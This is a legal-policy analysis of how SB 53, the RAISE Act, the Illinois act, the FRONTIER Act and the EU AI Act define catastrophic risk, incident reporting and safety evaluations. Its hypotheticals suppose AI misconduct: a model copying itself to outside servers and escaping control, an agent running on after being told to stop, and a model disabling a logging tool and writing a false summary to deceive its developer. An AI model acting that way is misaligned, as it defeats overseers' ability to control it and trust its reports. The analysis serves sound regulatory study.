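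Property can be "tangible or intangible", which should cover stolen bank balances and destroyed data, but it is less clear whether lost income counts. If a power cut ruins $150 million of stock and equipment and costs businesses $1.25 billion in sales, the total is $1.4 billion, but a developer would argue that only the $150 million is damage to property. SB 1047 adjusted its dollar amounts for inflation every year, but the definitions in SB 53 and the FRONTIER Act use fixed amounts, so they will gradually cover less serious harm. At 3 percent inflation, $1 billion in twenty years would be worth about $550 million today.

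"A single incident" has no definition either. One release of a pathogen is presumably one incident, even if people fall ill in forty countries over six months. A self-copying program that damages 3,000 companies is probably one as well. Repeated acts are harder to classify. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis for a July hearing, describes an earlier version of the bill that covered harm from "a single incident, scheme, or course of conduct". Legislators later deleted "scheme, or course of conduct", and a court could take the deletion as evidence that they did not want separate acts added together.

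SB 53 leaves some room to argue that deaths need not come from a single incident, because it has no comma before "arising from a single incident". The phrase directly follows "property", and courts often apply a qualifying phrase only to the words nearest to it. But the requirement that the harm come from a weapon, a crime or an escape depends on the same phrase, so this reading would remove that requirement for deaths too, and the law would cover any 51 deaths to which a model contributed. A court would almost certainly reject this. The same committee's September analysis, also titled *SB 53* (2025), applies the single-incident requirement to both kinds of harm. The FRONTIER Act has a comma before "arising", which makes it much easier to defend applying the requirement to both.

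### What the model must be doing

The list in SB 53 omits cyberattacks directed by a person, which are a common kind of misuse. Suppose a criminal uses a frontier model to write malicious software and then directs an attack that destroys $2 billion of data. The software is not one of the four listed types of weapon. The criminal was overseeing the model, so it did not act without human oversight, and it did not evade anyone's control. The risk of such an attack is therefore not catastrophic under SB 53. The July version would have covered it, because it included a model's capacity to "conduct or assist in a cyberattack", and SB 1047 covered "precise instructions" for attacks on critical infrastructure. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) notes that several companies had already found people using their models for offensive cyberattacks,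 so the omission matters in practice.

The FRONTIER Act, as introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives, fills this gap by adding "cyber" to the list of weapons, though it does not define a cyber weapon. It also replaces "expert-level assistance" with "assistance that is not publicly available". This avoids arguments about how good an expert has to be, but a developer could now argue that any help its public chatbot gives is publicly available, because anyone can use the chatbot. Elsewhere in the definition, the drafters guarded against this by requiring a public source "other than a foundation model", but they did not repeat those words here. A judge would probably read the provision as if it included them, since otherwise a developer could remove a risk from the definition by releasing the model to everyone.

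For crimes, the comparison with a human raises the issue of intent. Theft by false pretense normally requires a person to lie knowingly. If a model invents a false claim about an investment and customers lose their money, the developer can argue that a human who made the same honest mistake would have committed no crime. The prosecution would answer that the model had planned the deception, and might use the model's written reasoning as evidence.

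Evading control does not have to involve a crime, so a model that copied itself to outside servers and accidentally disabled an ambulance dispatch system would meet this part of the definition. However, none of the texts defines "control", and a model that refuses a user's order has in some sense escaped the user's control. Members of Congress may revisit the subject. Kelley (2026), in *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act*, reported that Representative Suhas Subramanyam wanted to add wording on containment after an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

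### The exclusions

The exclusion for public information applies if people can already find the information "in a substantially similar form" outside a foundation model's output. The September analysis connects the definition to advice from Governor Newsom's expert working group, which recommended concentrating on marginal risk, meaning danger beyond what society already accepts from tools such as search engines. If the steps for making a pathogen are scattered across forty published papers, a model that assembles them into a working protocol discloses no new fact. But no public source has the protocol in a similar form, so the exclusion should not apply. It probably would apply if one obscure article contained the whole protocol. SB 1047's exclusion was narrower because the information had to be reasonably accessible to "an ordinary person".

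All the American texts based on SB 53 also exclude lawful activity of the federal government. If the armed forces use a model in a lawful strike that kills 60 people, the risk of those deaths does not count. The exclusion does not cover state police or foreign armies. A contractor testing a weapon for the Pentagon might claim the exclusion, but the wording leaves unclear whether a contractor's work counts as the government's activity.

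A third exclusion, for harm caused in combination with other software, applies only if the model "did not materially contribute to the harm". The main definition already requires a material contribution, so this exclusion does little more than reassure developers whose models are minor parts of larger systems.

The exclusion for lost share value has more effect. If an AI-run attack destroys $200 million of a listed company's equipment and the company's market value falls by $5 billion, only the $200 million counts. Without this rule, a fall in share price could make a moderate incident count as a catastrophe. The theft of $2 billion in shares would still count, because the owners would have lost the shares themselves.

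### Three cases under six definitions

SB 1047 and the original RAISE Act used the term "critical harm". SB 1047 covered "mass casualties", which it left undefined, or $500 million in damage from certain causes. It also covered other grave harms "of comparable severity". The original RAISE Act required 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damages to "rights in money or property", but the harm did not have to come from a single incident.

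The AI Act sets no numerical threshold of harm for "systemic risk". The definition, on the EU Artificial Intelligence Act website, covers risks that are "specific to the high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose models and significantly affect the EU market, through a model's reach or through foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. The risk must also be able to spread "at scale across the value chain". High-impact capabilities are those that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced models, so the standard rises as models improve.

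The table applies these definitions to three invented cases. In the first, a model gives a novice expert-level help that no public source offers, and the novice uses it to release a chemical agent that kills 60 people. In the second, one developer's model, unsupervised, runs 150 separate frauds of $10 million each within a year. In the third, a model acting alone attacks a regional power grid. Nobody dies, and estimates of the cost range from $300 million to $3 billion. For the laws about risk, the table shows whether a foreseeable risk of such an event would count.

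| Text | 60 deaths | 150 frauds, $1.5 billion in total | Power outage |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53, New York and Illinois laws, FRONTIER Act | Yes: "more than 50" | Probably not: "a single incident" | Unclear: damage to "property" |
| SB 1047 (vetoed) | Probably: "mass casualties" | Probably: $500 million, with no single-incident limit | Yes if damage reaches $500 million; otherwise "comparable severity" |
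| Original RAISE Act (repealed) | No: "one hundred or more" | Probably: "rights in money or property" | Unclear: $1 billion in damages |
| Model strict liability bill | No: 100 deaths | Unclear: twelve-month total, but only "damage to property" | Yes if the disruption is "significant" |
| EU AI Act | Probably: "public health, safety" | Unclear: "specific to the high-impact capabilities" | Probably: "public security" |

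The model bill adds up property damage over any twelve months, which seems to suit the frauds, but it refers only to "damage to property", whereas SB 53 refers to damage or loss. A developer would argue that stolen money is not damaged, and adding "or loss of" would remove that argument. If the same frauds were spread evenly over two years, each year's total would be $750 million, which is below the threshold. Under the European rules, the answer depends on whether older and weaker models could run the same frauds, because if they could, the risk would not be specific to the most advanced models.

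The result in California reverses if the 60 people in the first case die because a model used by a hospital network recommends the wrong dose. The risk is then not catastrophic under SB 53, because the case involves no weapon, intentional crime or escape from control. The European definition might still apply, since it includes harm to public health without requiring a particular cause.

### The dispute over high thresholds

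Supporters of high thresholds argue that they limit the burden on developers to extreme dangers. *What does SB 1047 do and why is it needed?*, an explainer supporting the bill, says it focuses on "models capable of causing extraordinary harms". In IAPP's *NY sends AI frontier model bill to the governor's desk*, Alex Bores, who sponsored the original RAISE Act, argued that the act held companies to "even less than what they promised". But according to MultiState, Governor Hochul reportedly threatened to veto the act unless California's text replaced it, and the two sides then compromised.

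High thresholds may also help a bill to pass, but the evidence is mixed. The September analysis explains that legislators narrowed SB 53 to meet opponents' concerns, including by refining definitions and adding exclusions. They also removed mandatory audits and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, so it is unclear how much the definition helped. Legislators lowered the casualty threshold from more than 100 people to more than 50, which broadened the definition. Major trade groups still opposed the bill unless it was amended further. In the parts of the SB 1047 veto message that the analysis quotes, Governor Newsom objected to the bill's focus on large models and its failure to consider whether a system was used in high-risk settings. He did not object that the harm threshold was too low.

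Critics point to harms that the thresholds omit. The same analysis lists cloned voices in financial scams, manipulation of public opinion, job losses and dependence on a few models among the risks of frontier AI, but hardly any of these could meet SB 53's definition. Khan (2026), in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, a commentary for the Institute for Security and Technology, makes a similar point about OpenAI's proposal for a federal framework. Khan calls the proposal's narrow idea of safety defensible, because it covers catastrophe, but also convenient for developers, because it leaves out privacy, discrimination, fraud and consumer harm.

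Several requirements in SB 53 can together exclude psychological harm. The law refers to "serious injury" here but to "bodily injury" in its definition of incidents, so a lawyer could argue that serious mental illness counts. That argument would not help 200 people whom a chatbot had harmed over a year of conversations, because their injuries would not arise from a single incident and the chatbot would probably not have done anything on the list. The model strict liability bill would cover 100 deaths from such conversations within twelve months, if the victims' families could prove that the chatbot caused them.

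Cumulative counting also has a drawback, because the total depends on a product's popularity as well as its danger. If a billion people ask a model for medical advice in a year and it makes a fatal error for one in ten million of them, 100 people die. The model bill would treat this as a catastrophe even if the same advice had saved thousands. Restoring "scheme, or course of conduct" to SB 53 would be a more limited change. It would cover 150 frauds in one operation without adding together all of a popular model's unrelated errors.

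### A threshold with no definition

OpenAI's proposed federal framework, published on 2 June 2026, would require companies to evaluate their models for severe risks. It would also protect employees who report such risks and preserve liability for "severe harms". Khan objects that the proposal never defines "severe risk", although its provisions on evaluation, whistleblowers and liability all depend on the term. The proposal names areas of concern, including cyberattacks, weapons, loss of control and recursive self-improvement (AI speeding up the development of AI). But it doesn't say how much harm, or what probability of it, makes a risk severe, and Khan points out that the last two areas have no accepted method of measurement.

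The gap would matter most to an individual employee. Suppose an engineer warns a regulator that a new model can find flaws in hospital software, and the company fires her. If the statute protects reports of "severe risks" without defining the term, she cannot know before she speaks whether her warning qualifies, and the company can argue afterwards that it did not. A numerical definition might exclude her warning, but she could check that before reporting.

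OpenAI's document is a policy proposal, which would not normally include a definitions section. It recommends building on the California, New York and Illinois laws, so Congress could adopt their definition of catastrophic risk. That would specify how much harm is required and which causes count, but "foreseeable and material" would still not specify how probable the harm must be.

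## Which incidents must be reported, to whom and how fast?

The American texts use the term "critical safety incident" for events, as distinct from catastrophic risks, which can exist for years without producing an event to report. Frontier developers of every size must report any critical safety incident that involves their models. California's requirement took effect in January 2026. New York's begins on 1 January 2027, and the Illinois act takes effect on the same day, according to the bill-tracking service BillTrack50. The European Union's AI Act uses a different category, the "serious incident".

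### Four kinds of incident

California's SB 53 lists four kinds of critical safety incident. New York's RAISE Act, whose definitions are in the New York State Senate's *Section 1420* (2026), repeats the list almost word for word, as does the act that the Illinois General Assembly passed. The FRONTIER Act, still before the U.S. House of Representatives, keeps the four kinds but removes a condition from two of them.

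| Event | California, New York, Illinois | FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|
| Unauthorized access to, modification of, or exfiltration (copying out) of a frontier model's weights | Only if death or bodily injury results | Always |
| Harm from the "materialization" of a catastrophic risk | Always | Always |
| Loss of control of a frontier model | Only if it causes death or bodily injury | Always |
| A model's use of deception to subvert its developer's controls or monitoring | Only outside a test designed to elicit it, and only if it shows materially increased catastrophic risk | Same conditions |

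California's legislators added the injury condition on purpose. The September 2025 analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection lists it among the changes that addressed opponents' concerns, and explains that certain categories now cover only incidents that "actually result in harm". The same analysis says reporting is meant to deal with potential harms before they become catastrophes. For stolen weights, the condition works against that aim, because a warning is most useful before the thieves have used the model.

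Injury is also a poor measure of how serious a theft is. If burglars break a guard's wrist while carrying drives with model weights out of a data center, the theft arguably "results in" bodily injury, and the developer must report it. If a foreign intelligence service copies the same weights over the network, nobody is hurt, so the developer doesn't have to report the theft to the state. That theft could become reportable later if someone uses the model to injure a person, but only if the developer learns of the connection.

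The FRONTIER Act covers the theft itself, but its wording also covers trivial events. An employee who opens a folder of weights after her permission has expired has had unauthorized access, even if she closes it at once. A stranger who downloads an open-weight model and fine-tunes it in breach of the license has arguably made an unauthorized modification. Read literally, the Act would require the developer to report each such case it learned about.

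Both versions miss some thefts because they cover only the weights of a frontier model. If thieves copy a half-trained model after 6 × 10^25 operations, the theft isn't covered because the model is still below the compute threshold, even if it is already better than most released models. Distillation isn't covered either, because it uses a model's outputs and not its weights.

The clause on catastrophic risk has no casualty threshold of its own. If a model helps a terrorist release nerve agent in a railway station, and good ventilation limits the toll to three injured people, a developer could argue that the risk never materialized, because by definition it concerns more than 50 people. The better reading is that the risk materialized when the attack took place, because the clause refers to "harm" without a number.

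Some harm must still occur before a developer has to report. The committee's analysis illustrates the duty to alert the police quickly with the example of a developer detecting that its model "helped develop a bioweapon". But if nobody has yet released the weapon, that discovery fits none of the four kinds of incident, so the developer would have no duty to report it. The FRONTIER Act has the same gap. Adding "or a credible attempt to cause such harm" to the clause would close it.

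None of the texts defines "loss of control". If an AI agent copies itself to rented servers and runs there for three days without hurting anyone, its developer must report it under the FRONTIER Act but not under the state laws. The federal wording might also cover an agent that keeps running a script for ten seconds after an engineer tells it to stop. Under the state laws, a model that escapes control and destroys $900 million of data is not reportable under this clause, because data loss is not bodily injury. *Comparison of California’s SB 53 and New York’s RAISE Act*, a side-by-side table by Gluck, adds "or loss of property" to California's wording, which would cover this case, but those words are not in the enacted statute.

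Deception is the only category of incident in the state laws that applies before anyone is harmed. If a model doing ordinary coding work inside a lab switches off a logging tool and then writes a false summary of what it did, that can be an incident. Deception does not count in a test "designed to elicit this behavior", but it still counts if it turns up unexpectedly in a test of coding skill. Lying to a user or an outside auditor does not count, because the model must act "against the frontier developer".

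The hardest part of the deception clause is the requirement that the behavior demonstrate "materially increased" catastrophic risk. The texts don't specify the baseline for that increase. It could be the previous model, the developer's last risk assessment or the same model a day earlier. The developer makes the first judgment, and a confident developer could reason that the risk has not materially increased because catching the deception proves that its monitoring works.

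### Discovery and reasonable belief

| Text | Ordinary deadline | Event that starts the clock | Recipient |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | 15 days | Discovering the incident | Office of Emergency Services |
| RAISE Act | 72 hours | A determination that an incident has occurred, or facts supporting a reasonable belief | A new office in the Department of Financial Services |
| Illinois act | 72 hours | Facts supporting a reasonable belief | The state emergency management agency and the attorney general |
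| FRONTIER Act | 72 hours | Facts supporting a reasonable belief | Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security |
| EU code of practice | 2, 5, 10 or 15 days, depending on the harm | Awareness that the model was involved | European AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |

SB 53 does not define "discovering". Federal health privacy rules treat an organization as having discovered a data breach on the day it would have known of the breach had it used reasonable diligence. SB 53 has no such rule, so a California developer can argue that it discovers an incident only when its investigation ends, and a slow investigation would then postpone the deadline. Route Fifty's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs* (2025) interprets the law this way, reporting that California requires a report only once an incident has definitely occurred.

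The phrase "facts sufficient to establish a reasonable belief" sets an objective test, so a developer that has the facts cannot postpone the reporting deadline by declining to draw the obvious conclusion. But the deadline starts running only once the developer has those facts, and a company with poor monitoring will learn few of them. The texts also leave open whose knowledge counts. Suppose an engineer sees the evidence on Friday evening and emails the head of security, who opens the message on Tuesday morning. If the engineer's knowledge counts as the company's, the 72 hours have already passed. Courts usually attribute to a company what its employees learn in the course of their jobs, so developers need a way to get such reports to senior staff over a weekend.

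New York's reporting clause, in the New York State Senate's *Section 1422* (2026), gives two starting points for the deadline, joined by "or", and doesn't say that the earlier one governs. A developer that had the facts on Monday but made its formal determination a week later could therefore claim to have met one of the two deadlines. Adding "whichever is earlier" would have ruled out that reading. The clause's history also weighs against it. According to Route Fifty, Governor Hochul first proposed a 15-day deadline and a duty limited to definite incidents, and legislators negotiated for a shorter deadline and the reasonable-belief test. The New York State Senate's signing announcement, *Landmark AI Safety Bill Signed Into Law*, also describes a duty to report whenever a developer reasonably believes that an incident has occurred.

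New York's legislators did not win a broader definition of the incident, so the faster clock applies to the same short list as California's.

The California Chamber of Commerce and two technology associations objected even to California's 15-day deadline. In a letter that the Assembly committee quotes, they argued that a developer may not know all the facts by then. This argument has less force against SB 53, which requires a short statement and lets the developer amend it, though it would be a good objection to a duty to explain an incident fully.

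### The 24-hour rule

All four American texts have a faster rule for a critical safety incident that poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury. The developer must tell the police or, in the state laws, another appropriate authority within 24 hours. The rule covers only events that meet the same definition of an incident, so if a group steals a model's weights and threatens to use them in an attack, a California developer has no duty under SB 53 to warn anyone until somebody has been hurt.

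In every text, the shorter reporting period for dangerous incidents starts when the developer "discovers" the incident, even where the 72-hour period starts at reasonable belief. A developer with strong but unconfirmed evidence of a dangerous incident could therefore argue that only the 72-hour period has begun. Using reasonable belief for both periods would remove that argument.

The FRONTIER Act adds two problems. Its paragraph on imminent risk names only law enforcement as the recipient of reports, although a public health agency could do more about an escaped pathogen. The Act also requires the 72-hour report "except as provided in" that paragraph. A developer could read this to mean that it reports the most urgent incidents to the police instead of the Under Secretary, in which case the government's specialist office would hear about them last. SB 53 uses the milder phrase "subject to",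 and the committee's analysis explains that a developer that has alerted the police still has 15 days to report to the Office of Emergency Services. The federal clause has no such explanation.

### The European stages

The AI Act requires providers of the riskiest general-purpose models to report serious incidents "without undue delay". A serious incident is one in which an AI system directly or indirectly leads to any of the following:

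- a death or serious harm to someone's health
- a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of EU rules that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

This definition, unlike California's definition of catastrophic risk, does not require a weapon, a crime or a model escaping control, so a single death caused by a model's wrong dosage advice can qualify.

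The code of practice for general-purpose models turns "undue delay" into fixed deadlines for the companies that have signed it. A signatory has two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five days for a serious cybersecurity breach such as the theft of weights, ten days for a death, and 15 days for the other kinds of harm. It then sends an update at least every four weeks until it has resolved the incident, and a final report within 60 days of resolving it. The AI Act's own rules for high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants, set similar deadlines of two, ten and 15 days.

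The code's five-day period matters because the statutory definition does not mention weights. A provider that has not signed the code could argue that a theft of weights, by itself, is not an incident in which an AI system led to harm.

### A theft in which nobody is hurt

Suppose thieves copy the weights of a finished frontier model from a large developer that has signed the European code. Assume also that every text is in force and applies to the developer.

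- **Monday, 9 a.m. (day 1).** Monitoring software flags an overnight transfer of 900 gigabytes from a server that holds the weights to an unknown address. A badly configured backup could explain it.
- **Monday, 3 p.m.** Engineers find that the transfer used the login of a contractor who left in the spring.
- **Saturday, 9 a.m. (day 6).** Investigators confirm that a complete copy of the weights left the company.

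Under the FRONTIER Act, the morning alert probably does not support a reasonable belief, but the afternoon's finding that someone used the server without permission does. Access is enough, so the developer need not know whether the copying succeeded. Its report is due on Thursday at 3 p.m., 42 hours before the investigators are sure. If the reporting period began only on confirmation, the deadline would be 9 a.m. on the following Tuesday, almost five days later.

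Under the European code, the company must file its first report within five days of becoming aware of the incident. If it became aware at 3 p.m. on Monday, the report is due by 3 p.m. on Saturday. If awareness requires confirmation, the company has until the Thursday after that.

California, New York and Illinois require no incident report, because nobody has been hurt. Then, on day 40, the police tell the company that the thieves used the model to plan an attack that injured two people.

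| Text | While nobody is hurt | After the news on day 40 |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | Nothing | Report by day 55 |
| RAISE Act and Illinois act | Nothing | Report by day 43 |
| FRONTIER Act | Report by day 4 | Amendment "as necessary" |
| EU code of practice | First report by day 6, then updates every four weeks | Update, and perhaps a new report by day 55 if the injuries are serious |

Other rules may require the company to report earlier. If it promises in its own frontier AI framework to tell the government about stolen weights, SB 53 would make that promise binding. A company listed on an American stock exchange must also tell investors about a cyber incident within four business days of deciding that it is material, but that notice need not explain how a stolen model could be misused.

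### What the report must contain

A California report must include the date, the reasons the event qualifies, "a short and plain statement" describing it, and whether it involved internal use of a model. New York requires the same four items. Illinois lists all four for its reporting channel but only the first three in the developer's duty to report, so a developer could omit whether the event involved internal use and claim to have complied. The FRONTIER Act requires similar information and lets the Under Secretary require more by regulation.

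None of these lists expressly includes the model's name, the number of people hurt, the cause, whether the danger continues or how the developer responded. A developer in California could comply with a three-sentence report. Reports under the European code should contain much more, including the chain of events, the response, a root cause analysis and any related near misses.

The short American form suits a 72-hour deadline, when a developer may know little, but the developer has no express duty to update it later. In the three states, a developer that learns more "may" file an amended report, and the FRONTIER Act provides a channel for amendments "as necessary". Suppose a company reports on day 3 that thieves took one model and finds on day 10 that they took four. It can leave the first report unchanged, unless the other thefts count as separate incidents. A short deadline makes this problem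 worse, because the only compulsory report is due when the developer knows least. A drafter who wants both speed and detail could require a brief notice within 72 hours and a full account within, for example, 30 days.

The reporting clauses also do not expressly authorize the state offices to ask questions. The FRONTIER Act lets the Under Secretary order an outside assessment after a critical safety incident, but only of the very large developers.

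### Who receives the reports and who else may see them

California and Illinois send reports to emergency managers, who are used to acting quickly but may know little about AI. New York is setting up an office inside its financial regulator to receive them. A developer that operates nationally could owe reports on one incident to all three states. To reduce this duplication, California and New York allow their offices to accept compliance with an equivalent federal reporting rule, though New York still requires a copy of each federal report. Illinois accepts a federal rule only if that rule also requires independent audits. The FRONTIER Act would instead displace state reporting duties.

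Passing a report on is optional in all three states, so a state that learns of a stolen model does not have to warn the federal government. California's office or attorney general "may" send a report to the legislature, the governor, the federal government or other state agencies after it has "strongly" considered trade secrets and security. New York's office has more discretion and a list of factors to weigh, such as the severity of the incident and the need for coordination. Gluck suggests that this list may give developers a clearer idea of where their reports could go. The FRONTIER Act limits access to "personnel with a specific need to know", without stating whether these include staff at the FBI or the health agencies.

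Members of the public may also report incidents, as Governor Newsom's working group recommended when it proposed mandatory reports from developers and voluntary ones from users. The offices must review developers' reports but only "may" review those from the public. If a security researcher reports finding a model's weights for sale on a criminal forum, officials could lawfully leave the report unread. Having to review every public report could overwhelm a small office, so a better rule might require officials to screen each one for signs of an actual theft or injury.

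All three states exempt incident reports from their freedom-of-information laws. Developers are more likely to write frankly if journalists and competitors cannot request the reports. But California's exemption covers only a report "of a critical safety incident". A theft in which nobody was hurt is not, strictly, such an incident, so the exemption may not apply to a company that reports one voluntarily. The company would then have to rely on general protections for trade secrets and security. The exemption's wording therefore discourages companies from giving early warnings, which the definition of a critical safety incident already leaves voluntary.

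The FRONTIER Act is weaker still on this point. It creates a "confidential" channel for incident reports, but its exemption from the federal Freedom of Information Act covers only material from the independent assessments of very large developers. A requester could argue that Congress therefore chose not to exempt incident reports. The government would answer that the general exemption for confidential business information covers them, which may be right for most reports but would have to be decided for each one. The exemption for assessments also has a technical problem, because the Freedom of Information Act has since 2009 required new secrecy statutes to cite the paragraph that recognizes them, and the bill cites only the section.

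State attorneys general who opt in under the bill would receive copies of the reports. Those copies could then fall under 50 different state public records laws, and the bill has no clause protecting them from disclosure under those laws.

### Summaries of risk from internal use

Large frontier developers must also send the government summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, meaning use by the company's own staff and systems. These summaries are due every three months or on another "reasonable schedule". They are needed, according to the committee's analysis, because public reports cover only models that a company has released, while the most serious risks may appear well before release. An earlier version of SB 53 would have made internal risk assessments public, but legislators replaced this with confidential summaries.

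Small differences in wording change how strong the duty is. In California, the developer chooses the alternative schedule and only has to communicate it in writing, so a company could choose to report once a year and defend that as reasonable. New York and the FRONTIER Act require the office to agree to the schedule. California and New York require a summary of "any" assessment, so a developer that has made none has nothing to send. The FRONTIER Act requires "a summary of an assessment", which would be hard to provide without carrying one out.

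New York's confidentiality clause contains a wrong cross-reference. It exempts reports on internal use "pursuant to section fourteen hundred twenty-one", but the duty to send them is in section 1422. California's law has this duty in its section on transparency. The amending bill in the New York State Senate shows that New York moved it to the section on reporting without changing the reference. A judge would probably read the clause as the legislature meant it.

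The trade groups called the three-month schedule unnecessary and warned that criminals or foreign governments might steal the summaries. The warning deserves attention because a file describing every leading lab's weak points would be valuable. California requires its office to take "all necessary precautions", while New York sets a slightly lower standard of "all reasonable precautions".

These summaries might include some events that the incident clauses miss. If a developer's agent escaped onto an outside server in January without hurting anyone, the developer could mention it in its March summary. But the developer could also leave it out, because the duty concerns risk assessments, and a report two months after the escape would be too late for an emergency response.

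### Models that other companies have modified

The state laws cover incidents "pertaining to" a developer's own frontier models. The trade groups asked California to exclude models that unaffiliated companies had substantially modified. The enacted law has no such exclusion, which leaves it unclear whether a modified model still counts as the original developer's. Suppose a hospital software firm fine-tunes an open-weight frontier model, loses control of it, and a patient is injured. Nobody would have to report the incident if the original developer successfully argued that the modified model belongs to the firm, and the firm successfully argued that fine-tuning did not make it a frontier developer.

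The words "pertaining to" favor a broader reading, under which the original developer must report once it learns of the injury. The burden would be modest, because a company that has published its weights has no duty to monitor how others use them. New York's law lets a large developer assert that someone else was responsible for the harm, but that clause does not excuse a failure to report. A drafter could settle the issue by requiring the original developer to report only when it has actual knowledge of the injury, and by letting it name the company that modified the model.

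### The lesson of the 2022 cyber reporting law

The 72-hour deadline and the reasonable-belief test have a precedent in the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act, which Congress passed in March 2022. It requires companies in sectors such as energy, finance and health care to report major cyber incidents to the federal Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) within 72 hours, and ransom payments within 24 hours. But Congress left CISA to define by regulation which companies and incidents the law covers, and the reporting duties do not begin until the final rule takes effect.

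In April 2024, CISA published a proposed rule that would have covered more than 300,000 organizations, many of which objected to its breadth. The agency missed the October 2025 statutory deadline for the final rule, and the definitions were still unsettled in March 2026, four years after Congress passed the law. By then, no organization had yet been required to report an incident under the law's 72-hour deadline.

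The AI texts avoid this by defining the incident in the statute, so reporting need not wait for a regulation. The FRONTIER Act only partly avoids the wait. Its reporting duty has no start date, which suggests that it applies from enactment, but developers must report through a channel that the Under Secretary has 180 days to create. If a developer suffered a theft in the second month and the channel did not yet exist, it would have a deadline but no way to file the report. The bill makes the duty "subject to" the clause on the channel, which might excuse the developer's delay.

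A fixed definition also has a drawback, because only the legislature can correct it. The bill, for example, gives the Under Secretary no express power to define "loss of control". A statute could instead supply a definition that applies at once and let an agency refine it later. The original wording would stay in force until the agency changed it.

The 2022 law bars the use of a report as evidence in a lawsuit against the company that submitted it. The FRONTIER Act has no comparable clause, so a developer's lawyers may advise it to put as little in its reports as the law allows.

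### Near misses and false alarms

The case for reporting near misses is that they are much more common than disasters and often have the same causes. NASA runs a confidential reporting system on this principle for American aviation. Pilots and air traffic controllers describe their own mistakes, and the aviation regulator generally waives penalties for unintentional violations that they report promptly. If three AI labs each found a contractor's old login on a server holding model weights, an office that received all three reports could warn other labs. Under the state definitions, the three labs would not have to report what they found unless someone had been hurt.

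The argument against a broad duty is that important reports can get lost among minor ones. Suppose ten developers each detect five minor cases of unauthorized access a week. Under the FRONTIER Act's wording, they would file 2,600 reports a year, about ten every working day, and the Under Secretary must review each one. Developers would have little reason to limit their reports, because the bill penalizes a missing report but not an unnecessary one.

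This is a reason to use a different filter, but it does not justify waiting for an injury. New York's original RAISE Act covered the theft of model weights if it gave "demonstrable evidence" of an increased risk of critical harm. That test would exclude the employee's opening the wrong folder and include theft by the foreign intelligence service, though it leaves the developer to judge how much the risk has increased. More concrete wording could cover "unauthorized copying of model weights, or unauthorized access that creates a material risk of copying". For loss of control, a clause could cover a model that runs on computers its developer did not authorize, or that continues for more than a stated time after its developer tries to stop it. Developers could list lesser events in their three-month summaries, so that officials could look for patterns without having to respond to each event.

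Evidence from California's first year could help to settle the dispute, but the law requires no public figures until the Office of Emergency Services begins its annual anonymized summaries in January 2027, and the New York and Illinois reports come later. A total of zero in California could mean that developers had no serious incidents, that they failed to notice them, or that thieves copied a model's weights but nobody had yet been hurt. Because the law covers so few companies, the office may find it difficult to describe one or two reports without revealing who filed them, and may have to leave out details that other developers could learn from.

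## How can a statute require safety evaluations when test methods keep changing?

Incident reports reach a government only after something has gone wrong, whereas mandatory evaluations can reveal a danger earlier. But a statute that named a particular test would soon be out of date. Suppose a legislature required developers to give every frontier model a written exam on laboratory biology. Once every new model scored close to full marks, the exam could no longer distinguish a dangerous model from a harmless one, yet developers would still have to run it.

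Results also depend on elicitation, which means getting a model to show its full ability, for example by giving it software tools, more time or extra attempts. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) mentions "pass@5" results, which count a task as solved if any of five attempts succeeds. A model that succeeds in 20 percent of single attempts will succeed at least once in five independent attempts about 67 percent of the time (1 − 0.8^5). If a developer sets the danger threshold at 50 percent, this model would count as dangerous under pass@5 but not when scored on single attempts. Khan noted in 2026 that there is no accepted measure for some risks, including loss of control and recursive self-improvement.

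The main texts therefore do not specify tests or scores. They differ in who chooses the tests and whether that choice must meet an outside standard.

| | SB 53 and RAISE Act | FRONTIER Act | EU AI Act | Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act (bill) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the test | The developer | The developer, above minimums set by the Under Secretary | The developer, but the test must reflect the state of the art | The Department of Energy |
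| When it must happen | When the developer's framework says | When the framework says, subject to the minimums | Under the code of practice, during development and before release | Unclear, but the developer must take part before deploying |
| Internal use | The framework must cover it | The framework must cover the decision to use a model internally | The code covers it, but the Act excludes research before release | Developers must take part, but the deployment ban does not apply |
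| What a failed result requires | Whatever the framework promises | Whatever the framework or the minimums require | Under the code, no release until the risk is acceptable | Nothing |
| Breach in court | A broken promise or a defective document | The same, and perhaps a framework below the minimums | Testing below the state of the art | Refusing to take part or to hand over materials |

### Describing one's own method

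Under the State of California's *California SB 53* (2025), a large frontier developer must "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" a frontier AI framework. The framework must describe how the developer "approaches" ten subjects:

- using national, international and industry standards
- setting thresholds for dangerous capabilities, and assessing models against them
- reducing the risks that the assessments find
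- reviewing the results before deploying a model or using it extensively inside the company
- using third parties to assess risks and safeguards
- updating the framework
- protecting unreleased weights
- identifying and responding to critical safety incidents
- making sure that staff carry out the framework
- managing risks from internal use, including a model's circumvention of oversight

No clause directly orders the developer to evaluate its models. The duty arises indirectly, because a developer that describes a test in its framework must then comply with the description. "Approaches" is also a weak verb, since a developer that writes "we do not use third parties" has arguably described how it approaches using them. The New York version, the State Senate's *An act to amend the general business law* (2026), requires the framework to describe "in detail" how the developer "handles" the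 same subjects. That gives the attorney general grounds to challenge a two-line answer, but the developer could fix the defect by describing the same weak test at greater length.

The state can prove a breach more easily if the developer's promise was unconditional. If a developer commits in its framework to test before release whether each model can help with biological weapons, the attorney general needs only the framework, the release date and evidence that no test was recorded. If the developer promised such tests only "where appropriate", the state must also prove that a test was appropriate for this model, despite contrary testimony from the developer's experts.

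The developer may also change its framework, and has 30 days after a material modification to publish the new version and a justification. A company could therefore drop a test on 1 June because its next model would fail it, release the model on 2 June and publish the change on 30 June. The attorney general would argue that the published version bound the company until it published another. That argument is good, because the duties to publish and to comply appear in the same sentence, but the statute does not settle the matter. Requiring developers to publish a change before it takes effect would settle it.

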